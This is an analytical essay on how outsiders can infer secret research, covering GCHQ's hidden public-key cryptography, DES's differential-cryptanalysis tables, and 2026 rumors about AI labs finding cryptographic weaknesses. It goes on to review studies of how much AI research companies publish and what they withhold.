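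Three employees of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, developed public-key cryptography before academic researchers published it. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the key-agreement method that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ revealed this work in December 1997.

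GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the general idea, four on RSA and two on key agreement. It kept the secret for another two decades after outsiders had caught up. Because secrecy can last much longer than the advantage it protects, the 27 years between the discovery in 1970 and its disclosure in 1997 overstate the agency's lead.

An outsider probably could not have inferred the discovery before 1976. GCHQ would have published nothing on the subject whether or not it had made a breakthrough. It also made little use of the idea, so there was no product to examine. Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001) recounts that Diffie eventually heard a rumor of the discovery and visited Ellis in 1982. Ellis told him little except that the Americans had done more with the idea than the British had. The idea was already public by then, so the rumor bore only on who had discovered it first.

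### Differential cryptanalysis

Outsiders had more information about the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. IBM had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. Anyone could read the full design, which included several tables of numbers used to scramble the data. But neither IBM nor the NSA would fully explain how the designers had chosen those numbers.

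Hellman and other researchers at Stanford found patterns in the tables that they could not explain. Some critics suspected that the NSA had planted a secret weakness so it could read other people's messages.

Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers. It was very effective against some ciphers but surprisingly ineffective against DES. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, explained that IBM had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons for choosing them secret because disclosing them would have revealed the method.

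IBM and the NSA were thus about 16 years ahead of the public. The critics had correctly inferred that the designers were hiding something about the tables, but they had misread its purpose. The hidden knowledge had made the cipher stronger. (They were right about a separate weakness, the short key, which a purpose-built machine found by brute force in less than three days in 1998.)

To recognize what the patterns were for, an outsider would have needed to know about differential cryptanalysis already.

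### The rumors of November 2026

The most recent case directly involves an AI laboratory, and part of it is still secret. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic systems that Claude Mythos had found, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of the cipher AES. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) described Mythos as still unreleased. Anyone who read the results then knew that the company was testing advanced models on cryptography and could reasonably expect it to find more attacks.

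America 2.0's draft fact-checking page *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) dates the start of the speculation to October. On November 17, cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT. The Chinese newspaper article 科技日报's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) relays a claim by the AI commentator Andrew Curran that the online program had listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, and that someone later shortened the title to "Discussion." If Curran was right, the edit was a clue, since a program that had said "Discussion" from the start would have attracted no attention.

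On November 25, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. He relied on several sources he trusted, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Two days later he added that the result he had specific information about posed no imminent danger to any system in use. He had also heard rumors of results that would be dangerous, but was unsure how much to believe them.

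科技日报 reported that Aaronson gave two reasons for taking those other rumors seriously. Most earlier rumors about the laboratories' mathematical breakthroughs had turned out to be true, and he thought it would be a miracle if every existing cryptographic system survived an attack by the new models. These reasons rested on his sources' record and on what the released models could already do in mathematics, not on what the companies had or had not published.

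The story became much more specific as it spread. Within days people were saying that a laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said he had heard this "from a few people" and that Germany's cybersecurity agency announced that its experts were reviewing the claim. A previously unknown panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had also put up a website with a link to a statement it had not yet published. The panel and the coming statement were real, but they were consistent with either a minor or a major discovery.

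### A title guessed from its hash

Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of a paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about the result. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Recovering the text from its hash is impractical, but anyone who guesses the text can compute its hash and check whether the two hashes match.

According to Aaronson (2026) in *Now It Can Be Told*, Michael DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable to guess the title, basically by trying every plausible wording. The title was sixteen words long and began "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms." He could guess it because titles in the field use a narrow vocabulary and the rumors had already pointed to the subject.

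Aaronson could tell from the title alone that the paper would describe a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had based new systems on these problems because they expected them to be hard even for a quantum computer. Aaronson could not tell how the algorithm worked, and he assumed for the sake of discussion that the result was correct.

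Anthropic released four papers later that day, November 30, based on results from an internal research version of Claude. One contained the new quantum method, and the other three supported the security of lattice-based systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The method would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The review group found that it fell far short of breaking the current American standards.

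Aaronson's first claim had therefore held up, including his assurance that there was no imminent danger, but the claim about RSA-2048 had not. That claim had no named source, nobody had published a method or demonstrated a break, and the four papers concerned a different kind of cryptography. Readers could have discounted it in advance because the best-informed person to speak publicly was making a weaker claim than the people repeating him.

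### What the papers left unexplained

On December 2, the NSA announced that AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems currently in use. Before then, many people could reasonably have thought there was nothing beyond the four papers. *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) had criticized "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption just the day before the announcement.

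Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the encryption discovery was separate from Anthropic's papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but posed no immediate threat. He would not name the algorithms. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

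Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

The rumors that Aaronson could not trace therefore contained some truth. The laboratories did hold results about cryptography in current use, though no public evidence shows that they had broken RSA. Anyone who had attributed the rumors to the lattice papers alone would have missed the more important secret. Several hidden results may have contributed to the same rumors, although outsiders naturally treat the one a company reveals as the explanation for everything they had heard.

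America 2.0 shows how a careful outsider could miss this. On November 28 it rated the evidence for an RSA break as low, because there was no published method, demonstration or proof. The rating was correct for RSA, but it would have misled a reader who took it to mean that the laboratories had found nothing wrong with existing encryption.

Journalists have since reported more than the companies have confirmed:

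- Leading models found a major vulnerability in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking. Anthropic had known since at least October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November, according to a *New York Times* report that Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, summarized.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing their progress privately with the government since the summer. Officials asked them to pause this research, and it is unclear whether they all did, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

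Barrett (2026) reported on December 8, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the NSA disputes the reports of a request to pause. The disagreement affects how to interpret future silence from the companies. A lack of new cryptographic results in 2027 might mean that they had stopped looking, if they did pause, or that they had found more and were keeping it secret, if they did not.

The reported dates suggest that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by a month or two at most, unless it made the discovery well before October. These dates are a poor guide to how quickly a third company would make the same discovery, because OpenAI may have known what to look for. The companies described their findings as separate but have not said whether either had heard about the other's work.

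To make such cases easier to judge, the review group asked the laboratories to share the attacks they had tried, the systems that had withstood them, and how much computing power and research effort they had put into each, 科技日报 reported. With a record of failed attacks, outsiders could distinguish a system that a strong model had attacked for months without success from one that nobody had tested, which they can't do at present.

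### How well the inferences did

The table measures each lead from the hidden discovery until outsiders could match it or read about it. Any such list can include only secrets that came out at least in part, so these cases probably make hidden research look easier to detect than it is.

| Case | Signal available to outsiders | What outsiders inferred | What was true | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
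| Carbon as a moderator, 1940 | None | German scientists trusted their own measurement and rejected carbon | Carbon works | About five years, until the US published an official account in 1945 |
| American fission research, 1942 | Papers stopped appearing | Flerov inferred secret work on a bomb | Correct, though nobody had yet built a reactor | About four years between the first American and Soviet bombs |
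| German fission research, 1942 | Papers stopped appearing | Flerov counted Germany with the others | A program existed but never built a working reactor | None |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ, 1970–74 | Almost none | Nothing until after others had published the idea | GCHQ had the main ideas first | Two to six years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Unexplained tables in a public cipher | Some critics suspected a planted weakness | The tables protected against a secret method of attack | About 16 years |
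| Anthropic's lattice papers, 2026 | Rumors, an edited program and a hash | Aaronson expected a major result with no imminent danger; others claimed that RSA was broken | A theoretical quantum method, far from practical | At least two weeks, if the reported program was accurate |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, 2026 | Untraceable rumors, then official warnings | Guesses ranged from a broken RSA to nothing beyond the lattice papers | Two companies found real weaknesses; the methods remain secret | Reportedly two months or more, and continuing |

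## Who publishes AI research, and how much

Universities write most published AI research, but companies build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted about 258,000 English-language publications on AI in 2024, up from about 102,000 in 2013. Of those with a known affiliation, 68.1% came from academia, 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from companies and 4.6% from nonprofits. Companies' share of publications is about an eighth of their share of notable models.

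Companies' share of the most-cited AI papers has also fallen. They produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2021 and 19 from 2022, but only six from 2024. These figures appear to exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 from 2024 and Microsoft to five.

Other studies have put companies' share of AI research at anything from 0.1% to about 20%. Most of the difference comes from what each study counted.

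### The most valuable startups

In July 2026, the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and his team posted a preprint on AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* quotes at length from Celina Zhao's *Science* article about the preprint. In 2015, Ioannidis had been the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing startup later exposed as a fraud, had no peer-reviewed studies. He wondered whether AI startups were similar.

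The team identified 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025 and searched for their journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints. It kept only papers with a company researcher as first or last author, because the first author usually did most of the work and the last author usually led the group. That left 2,077 papers, 1,389 of them peer-reviewed and 688 preprints.

More than half of the 317 companies had no qualifying paper. All 317 together accounted for about one in every 1,000 AI papers of 2025, or roughly 260 papers if the year's total was close to Stanford HAI's figure for 2024. The top 5%, about 16 companies, drew more than 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone drew nearly 40%, though only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

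Most of these figures are weak evidence about the frontier. Many of the 317 companies probably sell products that run on someone else's model and have little research to publish. OpenAI's citations accumulated over years, so they partly reflect how open the company used to be. The figure of eight employees is stronger evidence, but the 4,500 include people who don't do research, and the study excludes papers on which OpenAI's researchers appear only in the middle of the author list.

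The study also leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and other publicly traded companies, since a unicorn is private by definition. It did not track blog posts or technical reports, so Pachocki's and Kaplan's posts would not have counted. Many AI companies now prefer these formats to journals, a shift that Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, calls the "blogification" of research.

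### Company papers at the main conferences

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The study counted a paper as industry research if at least one author worked for a company. Industry's share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since.

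Industry's share of papers can fall even as the number of papers it publishes rises. If the conferences published twice as many papers while industry's share fell by a third, industry would publish a third more papers than before. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number of industry papers has declined, but the chart they cite shows only a percentage.

They also checked whether each paper supplied what another team would need to repeat the work, such as code, data and hardware details. Academic papers did better until 2017, and industry papers have done better since 2018, though the difference over the whole period was small enough to be chance. One explanation they offer is that the remaining industry papers are essentially academic research, with code and data that may no longer give the company a competitive edge. If so, industry papers look more open partly because companies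 have stopped submitting the work they most want to protect.

Published methods have become easier to use. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Coakley and colleagues estimate that other researchers could reproduce 64% of the papers from 2024 and 28% of those from 2014. However, they took their success rates from an earlier study that tried to replicate only 22 papers.

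*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looked for company funding in 49,811 papers from ten conferences by searching their acknowledgements for company names. Company-funded papers rose from under 2% of the total in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

These percentages are probably too low. Authors sometimes forget to name a funder, and a company's own researchers may see no reason to thank their employer. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The data end in 2022, so they cover almost nothing after ChatGPT came out that November, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in secrecy.

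In both studies, companies' share started to fall before the race to build chatbots, so that race can't have started the decline. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving to faster and cheaper outlets. Meta put its report on the LLaMA model only on arXiv, for example, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website. The pandemic had made preprints more common, and companies were cutting costs. If Gnewuch and Ruas are right, some of the missing papers had appeared elsewhere. But a company can also disclose less when it changes outlets, as OpenAI did when it left GPT-4's size and training method out of the report.

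*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) provides better evidence that companies often skip formal publication. It sampled about 9,250 papers with public code, most of which had started as preprints. Academic teams had formally published 23.2% of their papers, mixed teams 14.3% and company teams only 4.7%. At these rates, counting only formally published papers would miss most of the company teams' work and put their share of papers at about 1% instead of 5.1%.

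### Why the figures differ

| Source | What counts as a company paper | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | A publication from the industry sector | AI publications with a known affiliation | 11.5% in 2024 |
| Coakley and colleagues | At least one author works for a company | Experimental papers at five conferences | Peak in 2018–2021, lower since |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | The acknowledgements name a company as a funder | Papers at ten conferences | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
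| Houssard | All authors work for companies, or some do | A sample of papers with public code | 5.1% all, a further 15.5% some |
| Ioannidis's team, in Roughly Daily | The first or last author works for an AI unicorn | All AI papers | About 0.1% in 2025 |

The 11.5% is much higher than the 0.1% mainly because only the 11.5% includes the large public companies, which publish heavily. Houssard's total of about 20% is higher still because he counted every paper with at least one company author and sampled fields in which companies are active.

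The figures are consistent with one another, but they all measure shares of the world's published research. To estimate how much research is private, an outsider would need to know how much of its own research each company publishes, and none of the figures measure that. Companies could publish every result they had, and their share would still fall if universities' published output grew faster.

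### China and the United States

The number of AI papers a country publishes does not track the capability of its models. China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 7.3% for the United States. Yet Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

Epoch AI calculated the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding when the leading American model had last scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and was never less than four months. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The lag may have shortened since, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the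 best open-weight models of 2026 have been about four months behind.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Citations of AI patents granted 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| The 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 |
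| Models at the top of the ECI, 2023–2025 | None | All |

The last row comes from Epoch AI and the others from Stanford HAI. China leads on total output, while the United States leads on measures of the most influential papers and patents or the strongest models. The 100 most-cited papers are a better guide to capability than all 258,000, but an outsider judging from them alone would still think the two countries were nearly level.

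The publication figures don't identify a country for 39.3% of papers from 2024. Stanford HAI thinks changes in the database's records probably explain the jump in that share. Still, the United States would catch up with China only if its share of the unknown papers were about 27 percentage points larger than China's. The count covers only English-language publications, so it probably understates China's output.

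The American lead in models depends on the measure too. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was 2.7 percentage points ahead of its closest Chinese competitor on the measure in Stanford HAI's report, a gap Quartz described as effectively closed. The margin had swung back and forth since early 2025. A gap of a few points can take months to close, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI. China does not lead in models on either measure the way it leads in papers.

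Money and computing power probably explain much of the difference. Quartz reported private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese state funds have also invested an estimated $184 billion in AI companies since 2000. The United States has more than ten times as many data centers as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. A university group can write a good paper with a few processors but can't train a frontier model with them, so a country could publish thousands more such papers without necessarily improving its best model.

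Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, but companies show a similar pattern. After OpenAI, the most-cited startups in Ioannidis's study were Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Neither is known for building frontier language models. The study also found that Chinese startups consistently published more papers than American startups, even though the American group included OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies also fell outside the top five in the earlier count of foundation-model papers.

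### What inflates the counts

How fast AI research appears to have grown depends on which publications are counted. Stanford HAI's total grew about two and a half times between 2013 and 2024, while the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew tenfold in nearly the same period. So some of the conferences' growth must come from more researchers submitting to them and the conferences accepting more papers, rather than from growth in AI research as a whole.

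The AI-written papers adding to the totals now include some from OpenAI. *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin had criticized OpenAI for releasing so many AI-generated proofs and warned that this could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. Seven hundred papers is about a third of the number Ioannidis's team found for all 317 startups over 28 years.

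The 700 papers in that release are about mathematics and don't explain how OpenAI built the system that wrote them, so a count of papers by company would make OpenAI look far more open than the release made it. They are good evidence of what the system can do, though for that purpose the hardest proof among them matters more than the number of papers.

Other AI-written papers contribute much less. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers at the university, working with US national laboratories, assessed 135 papers written by AI agents. They found integrity defects in 114, and none of the 135 met all the criteria scientists had set. Checking only the finished manuscripts did not catch every problem, so such papers would be difficult to filter out of a database.

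Inflation in the number of papers also distorts companies' share. If AI tools doubled the number of papers from everyone else while companies published as much as before, a company share of 10% would fall to about 5%. Companies would seem to have become more secretive, even though their behavior hadn't changed. The conference and funding studies end in 2024 and 2022, too early for the recent surge in submissions to have affected them much, but anyone who repeats them for 2026 will have to account for it.

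### Papers that follow released models

Much public research is about models that companies have already released. Researchers test a new model on benchmarks, look for ways to make it misbehave, or try it out in medicine or law, and most can't start until they have access to it. Stanford HAI counted about 34,000 publications on generative AI in 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, and called the growth sharp. A rise in papers on released models shows that a capability has reached the public, perhaps long after a company first had it.

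The study by Coakley and colleagues is an example. They compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with open-weight ones, to find out which could read papers reliably enough. They could not have read 56,800 papers this way before such models existed. Their paper now counts as another publication about AI, although it was not meant to help anyone build a better model and contains nothing that would.

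University researchers often have to work on other people's models because they lack the computing power to train large ones. Universities are also losing people. Houssard cites an estimate that 70% of new PhDs in AI go straight into industry.

Formal publication adds to the delay. In Houssard's sample, academic teams took about a year on average to go from preprint to publication, and teams with a company author took 14 months. Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers typically receive the most citations two years after publication. A ranking by citations in 2026 therefore mostly reflects work from 2024 or earlier, when the best models were several generations behind those of 2026.

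Papers that introduce new methods can come before the models that use them, as the transformer paper did. An outsider looking for early signs of progress would want to count these papers separately, but none of these studies does. Coakley and colleagues separate experimental papers from theoretical ones, but this doesn't help much because a paper on a new way to train a model and a paper testing someone else's chatbot both count as experimental. Experimental papers made up 94% of the papers at the five conferences in 2024.

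### Research priorities

Some people count papers by topic to work out what companies are researching. Gnewuch and Ruas found that language accounted for 31% of the company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 and computer vision for 27%. Only 3% were about the web and information retrieval, the field behind search engines, although it supplied about 5% of all the papers in their collection. Google and Baidu both appear in the study and both run search engines. They may have published less about search because it was their main business, so the low share is poor evidence that they cared little about it.

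Houssard found that papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones. Readers can't tell from the papers whether companies work on fewer topics or publish on only some of the topics they work on.

Companies also withhold much of their work on making language models more capable, as readers of Lennart Finke's estimate objected. If a laboratory publishes 50 safety papers and 50 capability papers one year, then does the same work the next year but withholds 40 of the capability papers, safety rises from 50% to 83% of its publications. An increase in a company's share of safety papers may therefore mean that it is doing more safety research or withholding more of its other research.

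## What laboratories hold back, and why

The people who write and review a company's papers know which ones it kept from being published, and some of them have spoken about it. Their accounts fit well with what the companies leave out of their own reports.

### The turn to secrecy

In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4, then the most capable model the public could use. The report ran to about 100 pages but contained almost nothing that would help anyone build a similar model. OpenAI said it would give no details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Three years earlier, its paper on GPT-3 had given the number of parameters, the computing power and a breakdown of the training data.

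Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a bigger reason than safety for withholding details of GPT-4, though he expected safety to matter more as models improved. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past. The GPT-4 report did not explain how to build the model, but it did contain one valuable finding, that OpenAI had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

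By February 2024, Anthropic had told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back findings about capabilities for competitive reasons.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, kept publishing openly for longer. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that publishing there had become much harder. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

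DeepMind blocked some papers from publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the laboratory also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, in some cases because it did not want to seem hostile. A person close to DeepMind disputed this and told the *Financial Times* that the laboratory routinely publishes security flaws after giving the affected company time to fix them.

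DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shares a great deal of research, and it publishes hundreds of papers a year. This is consistent with the researchers' complaint, which was about which papers it withheld. Seven unnamed people are a small sample of a large laboratory, and some former staff had left because of the restrictions, so they may have had worse experiences than most. Their account of the policy is more reliable than any impression they give of how many papers it stopped.

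### What developers disclose about their models

Developers that let anyone download their models usually explain much more about how they built them than other developers do. Five documents from 2024 and 2025 show the difference: OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, Google's Gemini 2.5 report, and two reports from Chinese developers, DeepSeek's on V3 and Moonshot's on Kimi K2. The table gives amounts of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. V3 and Kimi K2 use only some of their parameters for each token, and those parameters are labeled "active" in the table.

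| Item | GPT-5 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | No | No | No | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion active |
| Architecture | No | No | General type only | In detail | In detail |
| Amount of training text | No | No | No | 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| Sources of the data | Broad categories | Broad categories | Broad categories | Broad categories | Broad categories |
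| Computing power | No | No | Type of chip only | 2.8 million chip-hours | Type of chip only |
| Training method | In outline | In outline | In outline | In detail | In detail |
| Safety tests | At length | At length | At length | Almost none | A short section |

All five companies have since released stronger models, but Stanford HAI's 2026 survey found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still withholding the main training figures for several of their largest systems.

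Moonshot did not state how much computing power it had used, but outsiders can work it out. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so for DeepSeek V3 the total is

$$6 \times (37\times 10^{9}) \times (14.8\times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3\times 10^{24}$$

The same calculation gives about 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for Kimi K2. Both are around a thirtieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that California and New York use to define a frontier model. Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5 without guessing the number of active parameters and training tokens.

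Even DeepSeek and Moonshot described their data only in general terms, so a team that follows DeepSeek's published method and gets a weaker model may be unable to tell whether its training or its data was at fault. Naming the sources could help rivals, and it could also help lawyers bring copyright cases like the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their main models. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics.

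Part of the drop comes from changes to the Index. The 2025 edition used new questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The Index team also had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, and companies that submit their own reports tend to score considerably higher. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies in both editions, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six and Anthropic five.

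A company's total score on the Index is a poor guide to how much it reveals about its methods. Aigazine lists Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and DeepSeek at 32. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 as the model scored for OpenAI and R1 as the model scored for DeepSeek. OpenAI scored higher even though outsiders know far less about o3 than about R1. The Index also gives points for disclosures about matters such as usage policies and environmental impact, from which a rival would learn little about training. Energy use is an exception, since it would help outsiders estimate computing power, but ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

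Most of the companies publish many benchmark scores, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has seen the questions during training will probably score higher than it should, and readers have no way to correct for this.

### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

Patents do little to protect a good training method, which competitors can copy for much less than it cost to develop. A patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, and American courts have made many software methods hard to patent. A patent owner would also struggle to prove infringement, because rivals train their models on private computers. Google patented the transformer in 2019, but its competitors still built their products on the design.

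Companies also withhold results that could help criminals, such as a method that still works for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could be useful to malicious actors and that some, like compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. Companies seldom mention embarrassment as a reason, so the evidence for it comes mainly from staff, as it did at DeepMind.

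Companies publish to attract and keep researchers, who need papers to build a reputation. One researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is "a career killer," and some people left DeepMind because of its restrictions. The pressure to publish is weaker if every leading company has similar restrictions, because researchers who want to work on the largest models cannot move to a more open company.

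Publishing a method also lets other scientists check a company's claims and establishes who had the idea first. Outsiders may then find errors or improvements at no cost to the company. OpenAI's Pachocki said the company published its loss figures because laboratories urgently needed shared safety measures.

Some publications make a company's own tools the standard. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to other software, and OpenAI adopted it the following year. Every program that supports the protocol makes Claude more useful. Mark Zuckerberg similarly argued in 2024 that Meta would benefit from giving away its Llama models if outside developers built on them.

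### How this sorts the results

| Type of result | Why a company would withhold it | Why it would publish it | Likely mistake by someone who reads only the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Rivals could copy them | Hiring, credit for the idea | Underestimating how much companies know about building models |
| Training data | Rivals, copyright lawsuits | Few reasons | Crediting a method with gains that came from the data |
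| Safety findings | Misuse, embarrassment, help to rivals | Reputation, shared risks | Overestimating safety's share of the research |
| Applications in science and medicine | A planned product | Prestige, customers | Overestimating how much of the research is about science |
| Negative results | Embarrassment, little credit for the authors | Few reasons | Thinking that experiments and models fail less often than they do |

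Companies look less advanced than they are when they withhold methods, but withholding failures makes their models look more reliable than they are. The hidden results include comparisons in which Gemini did badly, so a reader would be wrong to assume that they are all impressive.

Laboratories may share less about an application once there is money in it. DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and more than two million researchers have used the model. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it initially withheld the code. The new version was more useful for designing drugs, and Google's parent company owned a drug-discovery business that was using it. DeepMind released the code for academic use that November, after scientists protested.

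Companies also publish little about what happens once people use their models. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation. The figure for academic papers was 6%, so secrecy is probably not the main explanation. The companies' omission still matters more, because they have records of how customers use their models that academics mostly lack.

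### Safety research that stays internal

People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* compares this with a comment by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They may both be right, because French-Owen was writing mainly about practical work, such as stopping models from helping to make biological weapons, and said that fewer people worked on the theoretical risks.

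Gao warned that colleagues might not find it as easy to publish. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher there found it much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution. If that is typical, published papers make AI safety look closer to solved than it is, because problems that nobody can fix yet are the least likely to appear in them.

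Anthropic seems to fall a little short of its promise to Albergotti. One of its staff said in late 2023 that the company would publish safety research even at a commercial cost, but that it did not publish everything. A senior researcher later said that people there are "generally very free to publish" and that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

The essay adds that much unpublished safety work probably consists of small engineering improvements that nobody would think worth a paper. Some researchers also worry that a model trained on papers about AI misbehaving will learn to misbehave.

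Other safety research would help rivals make their models more capable. A commenter on the essay gave the example of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to guide training, began partly as a safety technique, and it turned language models into successful chatbots. A laboratory that publishes safety research and withholds capability research would still have to decide what to do with a method that serves both purposes.

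The essay also considers less innocent motives. A company might keep a safety method to itself so that it alone is ready for stricter laws, or hide one that it considers too expensive to use. The evidence about AI companies is only anecdotal. The best evidence comes from self-driving-car companies, where Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in 2025 and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

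Whatever the motive, outside researchers have to guess which problems the companies are already working on. They may repeat work that a company has finished, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a company has answered it.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a company can examine research that the company will not publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI said the evaluators should have "editorial independence."

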